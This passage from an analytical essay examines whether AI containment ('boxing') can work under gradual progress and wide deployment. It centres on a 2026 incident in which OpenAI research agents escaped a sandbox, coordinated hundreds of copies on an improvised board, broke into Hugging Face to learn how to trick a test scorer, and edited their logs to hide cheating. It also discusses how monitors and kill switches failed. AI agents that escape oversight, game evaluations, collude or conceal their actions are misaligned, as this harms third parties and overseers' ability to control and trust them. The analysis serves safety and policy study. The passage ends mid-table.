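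The record is much less useful for judging Byrnes's case. He expects language models to improve gradually and a different kind of AI to overtake them suddenly, so he would predict a smooth record for language models. His view of their limits has held up less well. In 2025, he expected them to remain research tools, comparable to a search engine, rather than become autonomous researchers. He also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved however much money people spent on it, and Claude found a proof the following year. Language models that can do this might discover the brain-like method themselves, but Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care, because he worries about what happens after the discovery.

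Better evidence would come from a brain-like system itself. If one were useful but unremarkable for several years, Byrnes would probably be wrong that AGI will arrive suddenly. If a small team improved an obscure program until it surpassed the leading language models, all in a few months, he would look right, but there might be little time left to design a box. He therefore wants researchers to work out their sandbox tests while the new method still seems irrelevant.

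## Boxing when AI improves step by step

In the classic case, people have boxed a single AI and must decide once whether to release it. A developer whose models improve every few months has to make that decision for each model, and no model is clearly the one the classic argument was about. The developer also can't keep every model boxed permanently, because it earns money by letting people use them. Boxing therefore becomes a stage that each model passes through, which fits Babcock and colleagues' view that containment is for testing.

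### From the sandbox to the public

A model typically goes through four stages. During contained training, it runs in a sandbox and the developer decides what it can reach. During internal deployment, the developer's staff use it. A limited release opens it to selected organisations, and a general release opens it to anyone who pays or, if it is an open-weight model, to anyone who downloads it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, follows roughly this order, with separate safeguards for research, use by employees and use by outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), each model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Other developers also schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as a common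 element of their policies.

Once a model has passed its first review, OpenAI's employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. By the definition used here, the model is then no longer boxed, even though no customer has seen it. From that point, the developer relies on monitoring and the model's own good behaviour.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 13 weeks and keeps each one in a box for six weeks before anyone uses it for real work. The box then has a model in it 46% of the time. While each new model is in the box, the previous one is still outside, so boxing holds back only about 13 weeks' worth of progress for six weeks.

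If the developer doubled the stay to 12 weeks, the box would have a model in it 92% of the time, but the previous model would still be outside. With a stay of more than 13 weeks, two models would be in boxes at once. The public would get each model later, though it would still get a new one every 13 weeks. A longer stay gives the developer more time for tests, but containing a model is less useful once other developers have released models with the same abilities. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that people in the field widely see open-weight models as three to six months behind OpenAI's leading closed ones. If a model stayed in the box for six months, anyone could probably download an open-weight model with the same abilities by the end of the stay.

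### OpenAI's sandbox in 2026

The best-documented test of this kind of box happened by accident. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Each copy of a model worked as a separate agent. Many of these agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but some got both.

In July, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". It had left out its products' usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to one internal research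 model, similar in scale to its product GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes testing |
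| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that the agents were its own |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| Late July | OpenAI begins a two-week pause in some training |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces the pause and a set of new safeguards |
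| September 20 | An agent in training reaches the internet again, and a second pause begins |
| October 1 | The second pause ends |
| October 23 | OpenAI announces that it will train its most advanced models offline |
| November 18 | OpenAI describes its staged reviews and a system that can halt a model within 35 seconds |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

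OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the week of July 7 to 13, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the improvised board and that 700 of those agents joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

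OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found an answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

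These agents got out of the sandbox and into another company's servers while trying to pass a test that may have been impossible. That goal is far smaller than the ones in the usual story about boxing, where an AI wants its freedom or wants to run the world. A developer therefore can't decide how strong a box to build by asking whether its model has large ambitions.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) for two weeks. The two weeks had passed by the time it announced the pause on August 18, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned runs were still on hold.

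On September 20, an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. It was the first such breach OpenAI had reported since its August reforms (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). The run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until October 1. It also abandoned training the model involved and planned a new run.

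In October, OpenAI moved its frontier training offline. *Control Room* describes the other main change, a central system of the same name that tracks every research job and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. If the system breaks down, the models' output stops too, so a failure of the off switch should no longer leave a model running.

The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop a job. In September, such a system could have saved nearly all of the two and a half hours. It would not have affected the attack on Hugging Face, because for eight days nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

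### No model marked "keep in"

If AI improves gradually, no single step separates the models a developer can release from those it must contain. Developers try to create one by setting thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of a dangerous ability needs extra safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes the cybersecurity definition, under which a model is Critical if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

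Most of the words in that definition are matters of degree. A model might break into two of 50 hardened systems, then nine, then 20, and somebody would have to decide when that became "many". After the July attack, Platformer asked OpenAI whether the model responsible had met the threshold, and got no answer. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, "may" meet it. By November, OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes, and it released both that month.

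So even the framework's upper threshold only determined how many safeguards a model needed before release, and did not require any model to stay contained. That may be a reasonable policy, since a well-guarded model can be safer than a weaker one with no safeguards. But the decision to release then depends on how good the safeguards are, and a developer can always hope to improve them by the planned release date.

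Release thresholds also don't cover models that nobody plans to release. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype, so it would not have gone through a release review before the attack.

### What a test can miss

Boxing a model temporarily is useful only if its behaviour in the box helps predict its behaviour later. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get.

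That is good news about the product, but it also shows how much a test result depends on the setting. If a model misbehaved in one laboratory run in ten, a test under product settings would find it misbehaving in fewer than one in a thousand. Both figures would be right for their settings. In July the model was working in the laboratory without the product's safeguards, and some agents had far more computing time for reasoning than any customer could buy, so a test of the product alone would have made the model look a hundred times safer than it was.

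A model can also seem safer in a sandbox than it would be outside. It can't send money or read a stranger's email there, so its developer doesn't see what it would do with those powers. The developer might also test only one copy at a time. Much of what happened in July depended on hundreds of agents dividing up the work and passing on goals. One agent had reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others read the board, called the plan unethical and left. A developer that had tested only one of those agents could have concluded either that the model would go along with such a plan or that it would refuse.

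Rare behaviour is easy to miss too. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. A developer that runs 1,000 test tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the model will do it about 100 times a day.

A model can also adjust its behaviour to the test. The July agents reasoned at length about what the scorer would check, and some altered the records of their earlier actions to hide what might look like cheating. Babcock and colleagues had this danger in mind when they asked for logs that the AI can't alter. OpenAI still had the agents' written reasoning, which investigators could read afterwards, but the investigation would have been harder if the agents had left their plans out of it.

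### A run of good results

Twelve releases without a disaster, or three years' worth at four a year, are weak evidence that a developer's procedure is safe, though the developer will naturally trust it more after each one. If every release carried the same risk, that record would still be compatible with a risk as high as 22% per release, because a procedure that bad would get through 12 releases without a failure one time in 20. The actual risk may be far lower, but 12 releases are too few to show that. They are even weaker evidence about the thirteenth model, because it is more capable than the other 12.

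OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the July attack before it began. In late May, a team saw agents reaching the internet. When the monitor raised its alert on June 27, the on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. The team handling the July outage fixed the immediate fault without knowing how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI wrote in August that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Nobody has shown that past success caused these decisions, but each made sense only if the strange behaviour was a minor nuisance, as it had seemed to be until July.

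One remedy is to make developers write down why they think a model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

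OpenAI's own safety case had failed eight days earlier. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said the case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The model did reach the internet, and the monitors noticed. Because OpenAI had written its assumptions down, it could see at once which one was false, which a good record of past releases could not have shown. It stopped work until it had fixed that part of the safety case.

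### Failing while it is still affordable

Garfinkel expected gradual progress to bring small failures before large ones. The July attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", was that kind of small failure. It harmed a real company, but Hugging Face's staff stopped it on their own systems, and OpenAI could shut the agents down when it found them.

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on the evaluation that went wrong. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert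 is false. The company is also training its models to stop, or ask for help, when a task looks impossible.

In July, OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had broken into another company. In September, after the reforms, it took 15 minutes to notice that an agent had contacted a chatbot. The comparison is rough, because the second agent was doing much less and OpenAI had less to untangle, but the monitoring had plainly improved. The barrier and the automatic shutdown still failed.

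Gradual progress also lets developers use their current models to test containment for the next ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its new offline enclosure. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate. A developer that produces a new model every 13 weeks can test the next model's box with one nearly as capable, but the next model may still find a way out that the current one could not.

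Early failures are useful only if somebody notices them. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a website for Australian Medicare statistics in June, but the Australian authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found dozens more incidents when it began searching its records. Anthropic has admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such cases systematically and investigate what caused the most serious ones. Without this, other laboratories may learn nothing from one laboratory's early failure and have to repeat it.

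### Does the box hold for present models?

The fifth condition is that the box holds for long enough. It did not hold long enough for OpenAI's models in mid-2026. Agents reached the internet within weeks, while training and testing went on for months, so the time the box held (*H*) was much shorter than the time its keepers needed (*U*). These models were far less capable than the superintelligence that Chalmers thought would certainly get out.

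The accounts of both 2026 incidents describe technical barriers that failed. The agents did not have to persuade anyone, although the chat games had made persuasion the best-known weakness of boxing. When one agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as a form of manipulation.

The July sandbox was a fairly weak box, however. It still had a working connection to other systems, it ran without the best available monitors, and the people running it let the tests continue after seeing signs of trouble. On Babcock and colleagues' scale it was light containment, which they had recommended only until developers noticed a breakthrough. The failure is strong evidence that light containment can't hold current frontier models when they have a reason to get out, but much weaker evidence about whether a disconnected machine could hold them.

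Offline training comes closer to the classic box, but as of early December 2026, OpenAI had announced it only about six weeks earlier. According to EconoTimes, the company does not claim that its enclosures are impossible to breach, and says the July attack showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Its plan assumes that a barrier will sometimes fail and that monitors and a fast halt will limit the damage. That seems sensible for present models, because an agent that spends three hours sending questions to a chatbot has done little that its operators can't fix. But three hours might be too long with a model that could copy itself elsewhere or do its worst damage in a few minutes.

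OpenAI's reforms are also some evidence against the prediction that a developer in a race won't accept heavy containment because it would fall behind. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research, and it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So a leading developer can slow down to strengthen containment. But OpenAI slowed down only after its agents had attacked another company, and it was still releasing new models in November.

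### Who decides on release

In Yudkowsky's games, a single gatekeeper could decide to let the AI out. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. This makes it harder for an AI to get out by persuading one person. But the leaders who make the final decision also run a business that loses money while a finished model stays in the box.

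Developers sometimes hold a model back. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. On June 9, after roughly two months of restricted release, it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restricted stage let defenders benefit from the model's dangerous ability before attackers had anything similar, which they could not have done if the model had been sealed in a box.

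The US government had also begun to intervene. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement. Yet on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

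The withdrawal shows that a developer can pull a model after general release if it has kept the weights private. This stops further use but doesn't undo what people have already done with the model.

Limits on release can also leave defenders worse off. Platformer reports that the government made companies restrict their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of releasing them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff could not use the leading American models to defend themselves and had to use Chinese open-weight ones. The attacking agents were running inside OpenAI, which had switched the restrictions off. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders.

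Rules that apply only when a model is released would not have prevented the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was never going to be released. Constantin adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model either. A lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November addresses the stage before release. EconoTimes reports that the suit concerns at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments, and that the state wants a court to order the company to add safeguards.

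## Boxing when AI is spread through the economy

By the time a developer finishes testing a model in a sandbox, people may already be using similar models at work and at home. This widespread use weakens the case for boxing in three ways. Containing one model achieves less when similar models are already in use. A developer that boxes its model loses business to those that don't. People also come to depend on the models they use, which makes withdrawing one disruptive.

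### What is already outside

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the value of boxing a leading closed model depends partly on how far behind the open models are. Researchers usually measure this gap by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates the gap between open and closed models in general ability using Epoch AI's index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimate the gap only for hacking.

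| Source | Month in 2026 | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | December | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

The gap grows by a day every day until the next good open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The gap also depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking exercises and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

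These figures may understate the leaders' advantage. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests. Raschka adds that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

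More people can afford a given level of AI ability each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two, though they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Even a developer that boxes its new model perfectly can therefore expect models of similar ability to run on home computers about a year later.

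Boxing a new model can still contain dangers specific to that model. Two models with the same test scores may behave differently, and a new one might have learned to deceive its users when the older ones hadn't. Boxing it would then remove a real danger, even if its abilities were nothing new.

### Two calculations

Suppose a developer trains a model with a dangerous new ability and puts it in a perfect box. Its nearest rival is six months behind and doesn't use a box. Six months later, the rival releases a model with the same ability. Even if the first box still holds, it has kept that ability out of the world for six months at most, and the developer has to finish its work in that time.

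The delay will be shorter if the rival speeds up. It could be somewhat longer if the box slows the rival down. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), but a sealed model gives outsiders no answers to copy.

The leader can gain more time by persuading rivals to use boxes too. Suppose its three rivals are three, six and twelve months behind. If only the leader uses a box, an unboxed AI will have the ability after three months. If the nearest rival also uses one, that will take six months, and if the next one does too, twelve. The twelve-month delay depends on three boxes holding instead of one.

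The odds get worse as the number of boxes grows. If each developer has a 90% chance of keeping its box shut for a year, and the boxes fail independently, the chance that all *n* boxes hold is 0.9ⁿ:

- With five developers, it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.
- With twenty developers, it is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

With twenty developers, there would be two failures in an average year. For a 90% chance that all twenty boxes hold, each would need about a 99.5% chance of holding.

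In the example with three boxes, the leader's box has to hold for twelve months, the first rival's for nine and the second rival's for six. That makes 27 months of containment, or 2.25 years. If the yearly risk stays at 10% and is spread evenly over the year, the probability that all three hold is 0.9^2.25, or about 0.79.

Real failures probably wouldn't be independent. If every developer used the same sandbox software, the chance that all the boxes hold could stay near 0.9 however many there were, but a single flaw could then open all of them. The figure of 0.9 is also too high for the boxes developers have used, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet within weeks in 2026. A developer that uses no box has zero chance of containing its AI, so one such developer reduces the product to zero.

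The product is the right measure only if a single escape is enough to cause a disaster. For present models, the number of failures and the speed of repair matter more, because a developer can usually stop an escaped agent and fix the flaw that let it out.

### What a developer gives up

Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that an AI brings in more money if it can read a customer's email and search the web. A sealed assistant can tell a shop owner how to chase an unpaid invoice. Most owners would pay more for an assistant that can use their mail and accounts to find the invoice, write to the customer and record the payment.

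Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to give their systems all the data they can, which would create far more interactions than people could monitor. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million agents at once using leading models, or nearly two billion using cheaper ones. It is unclear whether customers will want that many.

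A lot of money depends on these customers. Stewart puts Anthropic's annual revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. A developer that boxes a new model can keep selling the old one, but it may lose the extra profit from being first. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% in a quarter. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition drives the price down. If a rival releases an equally good model while the developer's is still boxed, three more months of testing could mean launching after the price has dropped by two-thirds.

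The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think the most reckless company always wins. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares makers of self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe Waymo succeeded partly because of its safety, with some help from regulators who could revoke a licence.

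They also describe social media as a contrasting case, because researchers still can't easily trace a particular harm to a company's recommendation software. Boxing probably resembles social media more than cars. People notice when a car crashes, but customers can't see how carefully a developer contained a model before selling it. They find out mainly when containment fails in public, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

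### When people rely on a model

In a May 2026 Elon University poll, 65% of American adults said they had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) also reports that 39% of users felt they were growing too dependent on the models for answers. Frequent use has risen faster. The share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

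This reliance makes it harder to put a released model back in a box, though not to box a model that nobody has used yet. Suppose an accountancy firm has let a model prepare its clients' tax returns for two years and no longer employs the people who used to do it. Shortly before the filing deadline, the developer discovers that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. If the developer withdraws it at once, thousands of returns will be late. If it waits until the deadline has passed, the model will make and hide more mistakes. Had the developer discovered the problem in the model's first week, the firm could have gone back to its old methods.

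As a model becomes more widely used, withdrawing it becomes more disruptive, and its developer becomes more likely to learn of a reason to withdraw it. The developer could reduce the disruption by keeping an older, better understood model ready as a substitute. That would work for routine jobs, but not for those that only the newer model can do.

Withdrawals can also push customers towards models that nobody can withdraw. According to AISI, one benefit of open-weight models is that a provider can't change or retire them once a customer is using them. A firm that loses its closed model for three weeks has a good reason to download an open one before it happens again. If developers or governments recall models more often, fewer customers may keep using models that can be recalled.

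### "They won't"

Yudkowsky and Soares first answer the question of whether developers can box an AI with "They won't", and then argue that a box wouldn't work anyway. They recall that, about fifteen years before they wrote, sceptics thought nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom, so the debate was about whether a box could be both safe and useful. They now find the idea that laboratories might box an advanced AI "rather quaint", because laboratories are trying as hard as they can to connect their models to the internet. They think a company that held back would leave the future to a more reckless company's AI.

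Events in 2026 support most of this. OpenAI moved its training offline, so "they won't" was too strong a prediction about training. But it did so only after the July attack, and it still sells models that customers connect to the internet.

Some people who work on AI safety think that arguments like Yudkowsky's helped bring this about. In their account, technological optimists once suggested putting dangerous AI in a box, but Yudkowsky persuaded them that the box would fail, and the optimists concluded that trying was pointless. When companies began to connect language models to the web, hardly anyone demanded that they wait. The critics suggest that more pressure might have delayed the first chatbots with web access by a year or two.

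One of these critics had proposed training an AI on data with no information about people or computers, keeping it in a sandbox, and selling only the games and artwork it produced. Alignment researchers could study it in the meantime. Others in the field objected that the plan would fail with an extremely capable superintelligence, which could realize it was in a simulation and break out. The critic answered that studying weaker systems safely might speed up alignment research enough to matter.

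It is hard to tell how much harm the arguments did. The critics concede that nobody can know what a campaign for boxing would have achieved, and some accept that AI companies would probably have resisted it. The profits from connected models are enough to explain what the companies did. Yudkowsky's argument was about minds far beyond human ability, so it never implied that a box was useless for testing weaker ones. But listeners could easily draw that conclusion, and if regulators or the public did, the argument would have removed a source of outside pressure on companies that had little other reason to box their models.

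### Is all control futile?

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called attempts to control AI "all futile" in his Foreign Policy article *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. His examples include restricting a model to selected users, export controls, blocking certain questions, kill switches and pauses in research. He argues that most of these measures apply in only one country, and that most don't affect models people run on their own machines.

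Schneier's evidence comes mainly from smaller and open models. The Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce Claude Mythos Preview's results in finding software flaws. It did so by improving the harness, the software that coordinates a model's work and controls what goes in and out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had also just released Kimi K3, which Schneier says rivals its American competitors. He thought any technical lead American companies had was only a few months. Effective regulation would have to be global, which he regards as close to impossible at present, so he wants defenders to have the most capable models available.

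The best reply is that a few companies still build the strongest models. AISI has consistently found closed models the most capable in its hacking tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models in a general ranking from September 1 are closed and the next four open.

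Money and computing power are more concentrated than scores. Six leading Chinese AI companies, several of which release open-weight models, together earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stewart. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the estimated AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If training the most capable models continues to require sites this large, a government could find and inspect them.

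Aisle's result is also narrower than Schneier suggests, because it concerns only finding flaws. Mythos Preview's clearer advantage was in turning flaws into working attacks, and the result doesn't show that a small model could match that. But open models were catching up at building attacks too. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

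Schneier is right that restrictions on the leaders can't permanently stop others from gaining an ability, but calling them "futile" goes too far, because a delay of a few months has some value. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Four months may be long enough to repair a known flaw in a browser, but rebuilding a hospital's network would take much longer. The Firefox attacks show that even a browser repair has to reach users quickly once it is public.

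People disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the systems used to stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic answers that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but doesn't appear to cover open ones. If it doesn't, it would review only models that the developer could still withdraw after release.

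### Slow diffusion and the case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less worried than Yudkowsky about AI spreading through the economy, because they expect it to take decades. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it and from getting people to use those products. A company can release software to everyone in a day, but its customers still have to change how they work.

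Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying until they had rearranged their factories around production lines, reorganised the work and trained people differently.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could cause serious harm. The health software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand each road trial only as far as was safe.

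Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The newer figures on near-daily use test their view better because they measure how often people use AI. Near-daily use more than doubled between March and August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades, but four in five adults still weren't using AI that often. The figures also don't measure whether people trust AI with important decisions.

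AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and their view that people can sufficiently reduce the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), cites the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American growth has been average and unemployment below 5%. These figures are consistent with slow diffusion so far, but they would look much the same if a change had only just begun.

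If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, slow diffusion would make boxing easier in only some ways. Developers and governments would have longer to recall a bad model before people depended on it, because a hospital that is still testing a model can give it up without much trouble. But slow adoption by hospitals doesn't stop comparable systems from existing elsewhere, and as they point out, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to do harm.

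"Building a galaxy brain and then keeping it in a box" would be terrifying, they write, but they don't expect this classic case for boxing to arise, because they don't think AI will become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They also predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's success in the 2026 persuasion experiments is some evidence against this prediction, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, and they had already objected to earlier tests on similar grounds.

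"AI as Normal Technology" argues for making societies more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of restricting AI. It opposes nonproliferation, its term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. It argues that such limits are hard to enforce. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known and the cost of training keeps falling. It also argues that relying on a few guarded models creates single points of failure. If one set of weights leaks, a society that prepared no other defence is exposed. If thousands of products use the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

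Kapoor and Narayanan favor defenses outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive message has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse won't work well. Mail filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They also want schools, hospitals and power grid operators to use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. They argue that this work is the urgent priority if restrictions provide only a few months' delay.

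Some of their proposals resemble small boxes around AI already in use. One is least privilege, a rule from computer security that gives each person or program only the access it needs. Under this rule, the shop owner's assistant could read invoices and draft letters, but couldn't open personal mail or move money without approval. The shop owner would choose the AI's channels, which a developer selling to millions of customers can't do for each of them. For this to work, many people would have to make such choices well, and some would give the assistant every password to save time.

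Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their approach carries a risk if they are wrong about superintelligence. They write that nonproliferation "might help to contain a superintelligence", while encouraging open models could make one harder to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from, so it is weaker protection against an AI whose first escape would be permanent.

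Resilience also requires governments to do things they have so far done badly. Legislatures have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of schools and hospitals have to improve their defences, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and think this is one reason restrictions look tempting.

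## Five futures tested against the six conditions

How much a box could achieve depends on how AI develops after 2026, which nobody can predict with confidence. The table rates five possible futures against the six conditions. Boxing is central if the outcome depends mainly on containing one system or one site. It is a temporary aid if it gives developers time to test models that will be released anyway, and nearly irrelevant if people can soon get the same abilities elsewhere.

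| Future | Single moment | Single place | Recognition | Closed start | Box holds | Use | Boxing is | Deciding condition |
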